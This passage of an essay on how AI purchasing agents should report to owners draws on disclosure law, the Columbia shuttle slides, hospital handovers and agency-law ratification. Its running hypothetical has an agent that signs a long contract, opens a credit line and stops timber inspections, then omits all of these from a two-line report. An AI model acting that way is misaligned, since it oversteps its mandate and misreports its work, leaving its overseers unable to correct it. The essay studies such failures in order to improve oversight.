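It's unclear whether purchasing agents would do better or worse. Contracts and payments leave records with other people, so an agent could compile a reliable list from bank statements and signed documents. But a programmer who doubts a report can run the program to see whether it works, while the furniture maker has no similar test for a credit line missing from the report.

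A direct test wouldn't be especially hard to build. Researchers could have an agent write a status report every three months in a business simulation such as Vending-Bench, then compare each report with the log. They would count how many of the agent's debts, promises and broken instructions the owner would have learned about from the reports in time to act.

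## How much a principal can absorb

An honest purchasing agent could report everything described so far and still leave the owner poorly informed. Its tables of holdings, commitments, deviations, unfinished work, risks and requests have 28 rows in total. An owner who has ten minutes before the first delivery and divides them evenly can give each row about 21 seconds, so the monthly glue order gets as much time as the 12-month contract.

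An informed renewal requires understanding, so the length and order of a report matter as well as its contents.

### The case against more disclosure

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) summarises Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider's book of the same name, about laws that require companies and professionals to give people information. The book suggests that requiring disclosure may be "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law".

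Ben-Shahar's "overload problem" is that one document often holds more than people can digest. A shorter document would help with that, but not with the "accumulation problem", which comes from the number of documents. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau developed a mortgage form that did well in its tests. At a real closing, though, borrowers receive at least 50 forms, and the improved one is somewhere in a stack of more than a hundred pages. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture. Every lawmaker who adds a form uses up a little of it and seldom thinks about what remains for the other forms.

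Ben-Shahar also doubts that better design can make disclosure work. He argues that decades of simplification have achieved little, and that people misread information in so many ways that a form designed to correct one bias can trigger another. On this view, lawmakers would lose little by abandoning disclosure.

*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. In *TMI?*, a law journal review of their book, Bubb treats how best to design disclosure as an open question.

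A status report avoids some of these problems. A mortgage form has to suit millions of borrowers, most of whom see it only a few times in their lives. The furniture maker gets a report about their own firm every quarter and can change the format if it fails. They also can't give up on disclosure, because they would then have to renew the agent uninformed. But the accumulation problem remains, because the report arrives among bank letters, tax forms and customers' complaints, and perhaps reports from other agents. An agent that considers only its own report will overestimate how much of it the furniture maker can read.

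Ben-Shahar wants lawmakers to ask what might fix a problem before they demand another form. The owner can do the same. A payment limit at the bank protects even an owner who reads nothing, and each such limit leaves the owner more time to read about problems that limits can't prevent.

### Looking something up and judging the work

Several research teams have tested how well people understand an agent's *trace*, the step-by-step account of its work that the software displays, with some encouraging results. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered 95% of questions about coding agents' traces correctly when a tool called VibeTrace drew the traces as diagrams, compared with 76% with an ordinary log display. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar gain among eight people using an interface for long-running agents. Their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, and their average time per question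 fell from 145 seconds to 90.

In both experiments, someone else chose the questions, but the furniture maker has no list of what to look for when deciding whether the quarter's work was acceptable.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

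In the first study, participants used the agent's normal display, which lists each step and adds summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right figure. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Most participants found the display long and repetitive.

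The second study tried three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps and another was a short text with links to evidence. The third listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct:

| Display | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
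|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. The steps usually were reasonable, but the agent had carried one of them out badly. A purchasing agent could truthfully report that it compared quotes, chose a supplier, placed orders and tracked deliveries, and the owner would find nothing odd. The owner would be much more likely to notice "Assumed that this grade of timber needs no inspection." However, each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences between displays.

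For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues improved the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each entry to the matching step in the trace. Participants made 48 judgments with the new display and 48 with a copy of the old one, and got 37 and 35 right, respectively. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers. They caught errors faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

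Their confidence changed more than their accuracy. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| What the participant did | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the old display, people who accepted a wrong answer tended to be unsure about it. With the new one, they were as confident as people who had accepted a right answer. One possible cause is that the new display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had met according to its own trace, even when the trace was wrong. A status report that marks its entries "done" could have the same effect.

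With 12 people, these numbers are rough, and the increase in misplaced confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a report by how well informed its reader feels. *DiLLS* (2026), which presents the behaviour of a group of agents in three layers, found that users were more confident in the failures they identified. One user said the layers made the diagnosis feel more systematic, but the furniture maker might feel the same about a tidy report that had led them to the wrong decision.

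Attention also fades over time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers who engaged less with an assistant's work as the task went on, and interviews with 17 developers who mostly made spot checks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without real scrutiny. The owner will probably read the fifth report less carefully than the first, especially if the first four contained good news.

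### A danger on the last line

In January 2003 a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater and presented their analysis on slides. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the slides, with comments by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information.

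The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Below it, the engineers had spread 11 short sentences over six levels of headings and bullet points. The last line gave the volume of the foam that hit Columbia as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test pieces as 3 cubic inches, which means the foam was about 640 times larger than anything the tests covered. (Later analysis put the figure at 400.) Senior officials concluded from the engineers' presentations that the shuttle was not in danger. It broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

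The engineers had hidden nothing, but the title reassured readers about the choice of model, and anyone who reached the bottom still had to do the division. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times, and Tufte read their meanings as ranging from a barely detectable effect to enough damage to kill everyone. He proposed the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

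More information was lost as the briefing moved up to management. The engineers had cut it to 40 minutes, and it became a three-minute topic at the mission managers' meeting. The board describes information getting "rolled-up" as it rises through an organisation, until weak signals drop out.

A better slide might not have saved the Columbia crew. Managers had already refused the engineers' request for pictures of the wing, and recordings show the leader of the managers' meeting hurrying towards the conclusion that there was no safety problem. The board criticised NASA for using slides where it needed technical papers, and *PowerPoint does rocket science and better techniques for technical reports* notes that a second group of experts reached the same view in 2005. A shorter presentation wasn't the remedy, because eleven fragments can be harder to understand than two pages of full sentences.

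The purchasing agent could make the same mistake by titling its page "Purchasing review indicates strong savings" and putting "inspection significantly reduced for one grade" in the last bullet point. A better title would be "Nobody has checked one grade of timber since week 5".

### Buried facts

Under the *buried facts* doctrine, courts in the United States can treat a fact as undisclosed if a company printed it where few people would find or understand it.

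Greco (2017), in *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings*, gives an example from 1977. A railway company described the voting rules for its shares in the opening summary of its prospectus and again in the main text, but mentioned in a footnote on the second-to-last page that those rules were no longer valid. The court held that the footnote couldn't make up for the misleading description.

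In *Vento v. Curry* (2017), shareholders were about to vote on issuing new stock for a merger. The bank advising the company on the merger also stood to earn fees from financing it, but the company hadn't stated how much. The company's lawyers argued that shareholders could work it out. One document listed $14.025 million in financing fees, and the bank's share could be found about 100 pages into another, filed months earlier, which disclosed that an affiliate of the bank was providing 40% of the loan. Multiplying the two gives about $5.6 million. The judge halted the vote because shareholders could reasonably expect to find such facts "in plain English in one place".

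Companies don't have to put everything on the first page. Judge Wald (1986), in *Irving Kas, et al., Appellants v. Financial General Bankshares, Inc., et al*, considered a merger in which two of the target company's directors were also the buyers' lawyers and sat on the boards of the buyers' companies. A shareholder complained that the company had scattered these facts over three pages and some annexes. Wald asked whether a reasonable shareholder might fail to connect them. She found no such danger, because a two-page section on the directors made the ties clear. The company had listed its directors alphabetically, which separated the two men's entries slightly but also let readers see that at least half the board had some connection to the buyers.

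Other courts have accepted footnotes and exhibits for details that an interested reader would naturally look up, such as exactly how many shares each director had agreed to sell. As Greco reads the cases, there is no precise rule, but the more important a fact is, the more prominent it has to be.

The furniture maker's agent can use much the same distinction. It can put delivery dates and account numbers in an appendix, but the skipped inspections belong on the first page, beside the 11% saving. The agent should also bring together the length of the timber contract, the remaining purchases and the cost of leaving, so the owner doesn't have to combine them from three tables.

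The legal test is still only a minimum. Judges imagine a reasonable person who reads the whole document, but participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study overlooked errors even when their only job was to check the answer.

### Fitting a report to ten minutes

If the owner has ten minutes, the agent needs a way to decide what goes into them:

1. The owner sets a reading budget in minutes.
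2. For each item, the agent estimates how much the item could improve the owner's decision, and how long the owner needs to read it and think about it.
3. The agent divides the value by the time and sorts the items by the result.
4. It fills the first page from the top of that list, skipping any item too long for the time left.
5. It puts everything else in layers below, with a line on the first page listing what is there.

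Here is the procedure with four items. The values are points on a rough scale, not dollars.

| Item | Value | Minutes | Value per minute | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped inspection | 16 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 minutes |
| Supply contract | 12 | 3 | 4.0 | 7 minutes |
| Credit line | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 9 minutes |
| List of all orders | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | Doesn't fit |

The first three items take nine minutes and give the owner 34 of the 36 points. The order list goes in a lower layer. If the report began with the order list, as a chronological one might, the owner would run out of time before reaching anything that could change the decision.

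Dividing value by reading time matters because ranking by value alone would let one long item push out several short ones that are worth more together. It also rewards good writing, since halving an item's reading time doubles its value per minute. CTXGAP's same-length rewrites suggest that agents could often write better.

The agent could use the remaining minute to summarize the order list, giving the total spent and the five largest orders. If that summary is worth even one of the full list's two points, it is worth far more per minute than the full list. Most long items could probably be cut to one minute in this way and keep much of their value.

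### Where the ranking goes wrong

Long items can make the method fail even when every estimate is right. Suppose one item is worth 6 points and takes two minutes to read, another is worth 20 and takes ten, and the owner doesn't have time for both. The method picks the first because it has more value per minute, so the owner gets 6 points instead of 20. The agent should check whether the most valuable single item that would fit is worth more than everything it has selected, or write a shorter version of the long item.

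Scoring items one at a time is a bigger problem. The price rise and the storage cost matter only together, so each would score zero on its own and be ranked last. The agent has to enter them as one item. Items can also overlap. Once the owner has read that nobody inspected the timber, a separate entry on its unknown quality adds little, so the agent should rescore the remaining items each time it adds one to the page.

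The scores may be badly wrong. Suppose the agent gives the dropped inspection 1 point instead of 16. With only the four items above, the inspection still makes the first page, because the order list is too long to take its place. But if the agent also has a chart of savings by supplier, worth 5 points and taking five minutes to read, then the contract, the credit line and the chart fill the ten minutes, and the inspection is left off the first page. A bad estimate does the most damage when the agent has many other things to report, as it will after a busy and successful quarter.

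The agent also controls how long each item takes to read. If it turns the dropped inspection into a 12-minute discussion of timber grading, the item no longer fits the budget, even at its full 16 points. Even if the agent doesn't intend this, training that rewards reports people like could produce long, careful explanations of bad news and short summaries of good news.

For these reasons, the agent shouldn't have the final say on what comes first. The owner can fix the order of the headings in the mandate and cap the length of each item on the first page. The owner can also require a sentence there on any breach of the mandate or change to the owner's means of oversight, however the agent scores it. If the agent lists its scores in a lower layer, the owner can check after a bad surprise how the agent had rated it.

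The owner could also keep two of the ten minutes for entries that the software picks at random from the lower layers. That would leave only eight minutes for the ranked items, so the credit line would shrink to a single sentence. But the random entries would give the owner some evidence of how good the agent's choices are, which the ranked items can't provide.

### Repeating back

Hospitals have a similar problem at every shift change, when one doctor has a few minutes to tell another about a ward full of patients. I-PASS, a fixed format for these handovers, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

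A team led by Amy Starmer introduced the format to trainee doctors in nine hospitals and compared the months before and after. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) covers 10,740 admissions:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm to patients per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
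| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handovers took about as long as before. The doctors seem to have conveyed more useful information in the same time, since the key facts the researchers looked for appeared more often in both written and spoken handovers.

The Hospitalist points out that a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the programme caused the improvement. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as expected if better handovers were responsible, but anything else that reduced mistakes would produce the same pattern. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the format, let alone from repeating back.

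Later results are mixed. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* reports that 70% of the staff who answered a survey thought communication and safety had improved. Records of about 2,000 patients showed no significant change in readmissions, infections or delirium. Those outcomes depend on much more than handovers, but the gap between staff opinion and the records resembles the gap between confidence and accuracy among readers of agent traces. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites improvements in a range of settings but leaves open whether the format helps more experienced doctors. An owner who has run a furniture firm for 20 years may likewise have less patience with a fixed format than a trainee would.

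People also skip the last step, in which the receiver repeats the main points. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) reports that receivers did this in only 25% of handovers at a West Virginia hospital programme that already used I-PASS. The share rose to 37% after the hospital retrained its doctors. The first step, stating how ill the patient is, appeared in 13% of handovers both before and after the retraining.

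A renewal form could make the step harder to skip. The owner would have to close the report and type answers to questions such as "What did the agent do without permission?" and "What must the firm still pay for if you end the mandate?" before the renew button worked. A program separate from the purchasing agent would then compare the answers with the report. If the owner answered "nothing" to the first question, the program would show the entries on the dropped supplier and the credit line again. The spare minute of reading time would be better used for this than for the five largest orders.

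Nobody appears to have tested such a form on people who supervise AI agents. It would reveal misplaced confidence, which a question like "Did you understand the report?" would not. But it tests only whether the owner understood what the report contains, so an owner could repeat the two-line report back perfectly and still not know what it left out. The form is also worthless if the owner has another AI model fill it in.

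### Four kinds of report

An agent can present the same facts in several ways:

| Format | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One-page summary | The owner will probably read all of it | The agent rounds off or drops the details that matter |
| Layered report | The details are there for anyone who wants them | The owner never opens the lower layers |
| Exceptions only | It is very short when all is well | Silence could mean that nothing happened or that the agent missed it |
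| Questions and answers | The owner gets the detail they want | The owner doesn't know what to ask |

A one-page summary suits a short mandate with few commitments. But it gives the owner no way to check a vague phrase, a problem shared by the Columbia slide, which was also a one-page summary.

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted an overview from which they could reach the details, as a layered report provides. But some missed information and still believed they had checked thoroughly, and one expected to check only some of the requirements in everyday use. The first page therefore has to be good enough for an owner who reads nothing else. The lower layers are still useful to an accountant, a new office manager, or the owner after something goes wrong.

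Exceptions-only reports depend on somebody deciding what counts as an exception, and that standard can slip. Foam had damaged shuttles before, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how managers came to regard such strikes as normal. After a strike on an earlier flight, the review before the next launch restated old assessments. That launch went well, and at the review for Columbia's last flight nobody discussed the strike, an omission that didn't technically break NASA's procedures. A purchasing agent could likewise report the first late delivery from a new supplier as an exception and treat the sixth as routine. A numerical limit, such as "report any supplier that is late more than twice in a quarter", helps because it doesn't change as the agent gets used to late deliveries.

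Question-and-answer sessions let the owner get information that the agent still has but left out of its report. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study asked for a way to question the agent about its reasons. But the owner may not know what to ask, so these sessions work better after a written report than in place of one.

A layered report seems the best basis for renewing a mandate as large as the furniture maker's. The reading budget determines its first page, and numerical limits determine which exceptions must appear there. The owner then asks a few questions, and can write some of them into the mandate in advance. The Columbia board imagined a manager telling the engineers, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." The owner's version could be "Show me that the uninspected timber is sound", and the agent would have to answer that it can't.

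## Which omissions make an approval uninformed

Suppose the owner never asked about the timber. They read the two lines, saw that costs had fallen by 11%, and renewed the purchasing agent's mandate for another three months. Two weeks later an invoice shows a $90,000 minimum purchase, and within a day the owner learns the other five facts too. The owner now needs to know whether the renewal is still valid in full, in part, or not at all.

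### Approving what an agent has already done

A renewal authorises the agent's next three months and may also approve what the agent did in the last three. Under American agency law, approving an unauthorised act afterwards (ratification) requires more knowledge than giving permission in advance.

Deborah DeMott, a law professor, led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. In *Ratification*, she explains that a principal can give an agent permission in very general terms, such as "buy materials". But approval after the fact has to concern specific conduct, and the principal has to know all the material facts.

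In DeMott's example, a lawyer settled an injured man's car accident claim for $25,000 without his permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund, and the other driver's insurer argued that by keeping this money he had approved the settlement. A Colorado court wouldn't accept that without looking further into the facts, because nothing in the client's paperwork indicated that taking the money would have that effect. An owner who clicks "renew" under two lines about savings and delays has done even less to approve a credit line.

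Courts describe the required knowledge differently. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Section 4.06 of the Restatement is narrower and protects a principal who didn't realise they lacked material facts.

These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, but they address the furniture maker's problem of what an approval covers when the person giving it didn't know what had happened.

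### The $55 share price

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) concerns people who approved a proposal they knew little about. Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a railcar leasing company. In September 1980 he suggested to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist, that Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had arrived at $55 by looking for a price that a buyer could pay mostly with borrowed money, most of which could be repaid within five years from Trans Union's own cash.

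Van Gorkom called a board meeting on a day's notice and spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no documents to study, and they approved the sale after about two hours. He signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, though neither he nor the other directors had read it.

The judges found the directors grossly negligent, by three votes to two, because they didn't know where the $55 price came from or what the company was worth. Nobody had accused them of fraud. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, had told them that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range, and no director asked how he had worked that out. If one had, Romans would presumably have explained that he had studied whether a buyer could finance the purchase, not what the company was worth. Directors may rely on their officers' reports, but the court required "good faith, not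 blind, reliance".

The 11% saving, like the $55 price, was hard to judge on its own. The price was 45% above the market, which sounds generous, but the directors themselves believed that the market undervalued Trans Union. The saving also sounds good, but the owner didn't know that nobody was checking the boards.

The directors argued that they had repaired the decision later. In October they had approved changes to the agreement before anyone wrote them down, and the written version made it harder to accept a better offer. In January they reviewed the whole history in detail, but by then Pritzker could probably have sued if they had withdrawn, so the judges held that the directors were no longer free to refuse.

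Shareholders had also approved the sale, with 69.9% of all shares in favour. An informed vote could have validated the sale, but the documents sent to shareholders referred to the company's "inherent value" without disclosing that the board had never studied that value.

Justice McNeilly, dissenting, thought the directors knew the company well enough to decide quickly. Five of them had worked there for a combined 116 years. The business world largely sided with McNeilly. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)*, a chapter of a free legal textbook, the price of directors' insurance rose sharply, and Delaware's legislature let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness. A Delaware court probably wouldn't make directors pay on the same facts today, but their approval would be no better informed.

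### Two accounts of consent

Philosophers disagree about what consent does, and the disagreement affects how much of a renewal an omission can undo.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two things that hospitals call informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits a proposal that they substantially understand, without being controlled by anyone else. The second is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. A patient can give either without the other. The owner who renewed on two lines gave the firm's equivalent of a signature. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial rather than complete understanding, so the owner doesn't have to know the price of every board.

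Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), treat consent as a waiver. People normally expect others not to cut them open, and a patient who agrees to surgery sets that expectation aside for one surgeon and one operation, so the patient has to know which expectations they are waiving. Manson and O'Neill also stress that people consent to a proposal as they understand it. Someone who gives blood for a cholesterol test hasn't agreed to a paternity test on the same sample. Similarly, if the owner didn't know that purchasing had come to include buying timber nobody inspected, agreeing to "another quarter of purchasing" didn't waive the inspections.

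The waiver account suits a renewal that fails only in part, because the owner can go through the expectations one by one: no borrowing, no dropping suppliers without asking, no uninspected timber. It helps less with the import licence, since the agent broke no expectation by waiting for an answer. For facts of that kind, it is better to ask, as Faden and Beauchamp do, whether the owner understood enough of the situation to authorise anything.

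### If any material omission cancels the approval

Under the simplest rule, any material omission would cancel the whole renewal. This would give agents and their vendors a strong reason to report fully, and nobody would have to guess what the owner would have done if they had known the missing fact.

However, it would also let the owner speculate at the supplier's expense. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can watch the market before deciding whether a deal is binding. Suppose the timber supplier's only claim on the firm is that the owner approved the 12-month contract by renewing. If timber prices rise by 10%, the owner keeps the contract and saves $7,000 on the remaining $70,000 of timber. If prices fall by 10%, the owner finds an omission, cancels the renewal and buys the same timber elsewhere for $7,000 less. The supplier loses either way, though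 it hid nothing. Most long reports probably omit something material, so most owners would have this option most of the time.

Courts have limited the rule in ways that remove much of the problem. In *Dean v. Bassett* (1881), the California Supreme Court upheld an instruction that an approval based on a misunderstanding is "voidable to the extent of the mistakes". A voidable approval stays in force until the person entitled to cancel it does so. An owner who hadn't heard about an idle marketplace account could therefore reopen the decision about that account but not the one about glue. Page, in *The Law Of Contracts*, adds a protection for outsiders. A principal can escape an uninformed approval at least against people who haven't acted on it in good faith.

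With those limits, the rule is reasonable. A material omission entitles the owner to reopen the part of the decision it affects, but a supplier who relied on the approval in good faith keeps its contract.

### If the owner accepted the risk

An owner who renews on a two-line report of three months' work knows that the report is incomplete, and so may have accepted whatever is missing. Section 4.06 partly supports this argument, since it protects only principals who were unaware of the gap. Courts have also held businesses to contracts when they knew that somebody had signed in their name, let the other side perform and never asked about the terms. By contrast, the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, describes a dispute over unauthorised text-message advertising in which a company escaped liability. The company hadn't known about the violation and had no information that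 should have made it ask.

An owner's approval isn't informed just because the owner knows that reports are generally incomplete. If it were, an agent could write only "all fine" and make the owner responsible for every risk it left out.

The argument holds only for gaps the owner could identify. Suppose the agent writes, "I have not checked our suppliers' terms for penalty clauses", and the owner renews. The owner has accepted the risk of a penalty clause. An owner who reads only about savings and delays has not accepted any risk of debt, because neither topic would make them think of borrowing. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains a similar rule for principals who consent to disloyal conduct, such as an agent acting for the other side in a deal with the firm. The agent must disclose every material fact it knows or should know, unless the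 principal has indicated that they already know it or don't want to know it, and failing to ask doesn't indicate either.

The owner may still have been careless. The directors of Trans Union were, and one question to Romans would have revealed the problem. The Delaware judges held that the approval was uninformed and that the directors were to blame, but they didn't treat the carelessness as acceptance of the risk. Carelessness can affect who bears a loss, for instance between the furniture firm and a supplier that acted honestly, but it doesn't make the owner's approval informed.

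### If everyone followed the procedure

A company with hundreds of agents can't easily find out what each manager understood when they clicked "renew". It could more easily check whether everyone followed a sound procedure, with fixed headings, entries drawn from the execution log, and time to read and ask questions. Courts usually judge directors in roughly this way. *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, an article by the law firm Ross Aronstam & Moritz, explains that judges look at how independent directors reached a decision and avoid second-guessing the decision itself.

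A report can follow the procedure perfectly and still omit the important fact. A purchasing agent could truthfully complete every heading that ethics boards use for research, and the owner would still not know about the credit line. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the renewal would satisfy the institution's rules without being an informed authorisation.

Having followed a sound approval procedure is not a reason to leave the agent's borrowing power in place once the owner has found out about it. A defender of procedures can argue that no method catches everything and that people need to be able to rely on a finished decision. This is a good argument about blame, since an owner who followed a sound procedure did nothing wrong, and a vendor whose agent completed it honestly may not deserve to pay damages. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* similarly separates the standard of conduct,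 which describes what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, the test a court applies afterwards.

The reporting procedure can sensibly determine who has to prove what. In Delaware, the directors who relied on the shareholders' vote had to show that the shareholders were fully informed. Likewise, after a two-line report, anyone who claims that the owner knew about the contract should have to prove it. If the agent completed every heading and another program checked the entries against the log, it would be fair to presume the owner was informed until somebody points to a material omission.

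### What silence conveys

An owner can also draw conclusions from what a report leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that, under certain conditions, a reader should assume the worst about anything withheld.

Suppose the quality of a batch of timber is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each value equally likely. The agent knows the number and wants the owner to think it is high. It can reveal the number or stay silent, but it can't lie.

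- If agents always stayed silent, the owner would guess the average, 3. An agent with a 4 or a 5 would do better to reveal it.
- The owner would then take silence to mean 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. An agent with a 3 would now reveal it.
- Silence would then mean 1 or 2, which average 1.5, so an agent with a 2 would reveal that.
- Only an agent with a 1 would have nothing to gain by speaking, so the owner should read silence as a 1.

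Real readers are more trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the prediction in laboratory games where one player could disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions, which suggests they kept quiet because they expected it to work.

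In the timber example, if agents withhold every 1 and 2 and the owner guesses 2.5, the owner overrates the unreported timber by one point on average. An owner has little chance to learn from such mistakes, because there are only four renewals a year and after most of them nobody reveals what the agent withheld.

Assuming the worst about an omission can also be a mistake. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings also tended not to display them, while those with somewhat lower ratings did, to stand out from restaurants rated lower still. A purchasing agent with a perfect delivery record might also leave it out of its report.

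The theory also depends on the owner knowing that the agent has the information. An agent that stopped the inspections has no quality figure to reveal. Its silence could mean that the timber is bad or that nobody inspected it, and the owner would need to respond differently in each case.

### "None" and "not checked"

In a *nil statement*, the agent states that it has nothing to report under a heading and notes what it checked. Without one, the reader can't tell whether nothing happened or nobody looked.

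The difference can be worth money. Suppose one supplier's terms have a 10% chance of including a penalty clause that will cost the firm $10,000 unless somebody finds it in time. A lawyer would read the terms for $700. The agent reads them in half of all quarters and reports any penalty clause it finds. For simplicity, assume neither the agent nor the lawyer misses one.

| What the owner reads about penalty clauses | Chance that one exists | Expected loss | Should the owner pay the lawyer? |
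|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.3% | $526 | No |
| "None; I read all the terms" | 0% | $0 | No |
| "Not checked" | 10% | $1,000 | Yes |

The 5.3% is an average over quarters in which the agent read the terms and quarters in which it didn't. An owner who gets no nil statements never calls the lawyer and loses an average of $500 a quarter to undiscovered clauses. With nil statements, the owner pays the lawyer $700 only in the half of quarters when the agent hasn't checked, which averages $350 a quarter, so adding those two words saves $150 a quarter.

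*Smith v. Van Gorkom* offers some legal support for reporting that nobody has checked something. The court listed the facts withheld from Trans Union's shareholders, and the first was that the board had no adequate information about the company's value, apart from a market price it considered too low. In effect, the board did not tell shareholders, "We have not estimated what the company is worth." The equivalent disclosure for the purchasing agent is "Nobody has inspected this grade since week 5."

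An agent can write "none" without checking, and the experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that a rigid format makes made-up answers more likely. A nil statement should therefore name the source and the period, as in "Loans: none, according to the bank statements and sent emails for the whole quarter". If that turns out to be false, the owner can show which record the agent failed to read or misreported, which is much harder to do if the entry was left blank.

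Owners may also stop reading nil statements when a report has too many headings marked "none". The agent could put all the headings it checked and found empty on one line, and list the unchecked ones separately on the first page, since the owner may want to act on those.

### A test in four questions

An omission makes an approval uninformed if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Was the fact material?
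2. Did the agent know it, or have reason to know it?
3. Did the principal lack it, without having knowingly accepted that gap?
4. Would it have changed the decision or its terms?

The answer to the last question also determines how much of the approval fails.

Asking what the agent knew or had reason to know separates omissions from bad luck. If the new timber supplier was close to bankruptcy and nobody could have known, the owner took an ordinary business risk. The owner may want to decide again after hearing this, but the report wasn't at fault. An agent always has reason to know what it hasn't checked, so it counts as knowing that it stopped the inspections, even though it doesn't count as knowing the quality of the boards.

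A principal who learns a fact outside the report, perhaps from a colleague in the warehouse, does not lack it. But a fact still counts as lacking if the agent buried it where the principal was unlikely to find it.

The fourth question is about this particular owner, whereas materiality is about a reasonable one. It is stricter than the total-mix test, which makes sense because the aim is to decide which parts of the renewal to reopen, and there is little point in reopening a part the owner would leave unchanged.

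It also invites hindsight. After a quarter of cracked tables, any owner will insist they would never have renewed. The Delaware judges avoided this by judging the directors on the information available when they voted. They ruled the approval uninformed without deciding whether $55 was too low, and left the company's fair value to a later hearing on damages. Likewise, the owner's renewal was uninformed even if every board turns out to be sound. The best evidence of what the owner would have done is what they wrote before the trouble started, such as the mandate and their earlier messages. If that evidence is evenly balanced, the doubt should count against the agent, because it chose what to leave out.

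### The six omissions

The agent knew, or could have found in its log, all six of the facts it left out, and the owner knew none of them. The results therefore depend on whether each fact was material and what the owner would have done with it:

| Omitted fact | What the owner would probably have done | What the omission defeats |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month contract | Renewed, but limited new contracts to three months | The power to sign long contracts |
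| Two marketplace accounts | Closed the idle one | Nothing |
| $25,000 credit line | Closed it and ruled out borrowing | Any power to borrow |
| Dropped supplier | Required written consent for any change of supplier | The power to change suppliers |
| Skipped inspections | Had the timber inspected before deciding | The whole renewal |
| Pending import licence | Renewed, and phoned the authority | Nothing |

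Omitting the contract, the largest item, makes only part of the renewal uninformed. Ending the mandate wouldn't have ended the contract, which probably binds the firm through apparent authority. Knowing about it would mainly have given the owner a reason to prevent another such contract. The renewal also doesn't count as approval of the contract. This could matter if a court decided the supplier had no good reason to think the agent could sign for a whole year.

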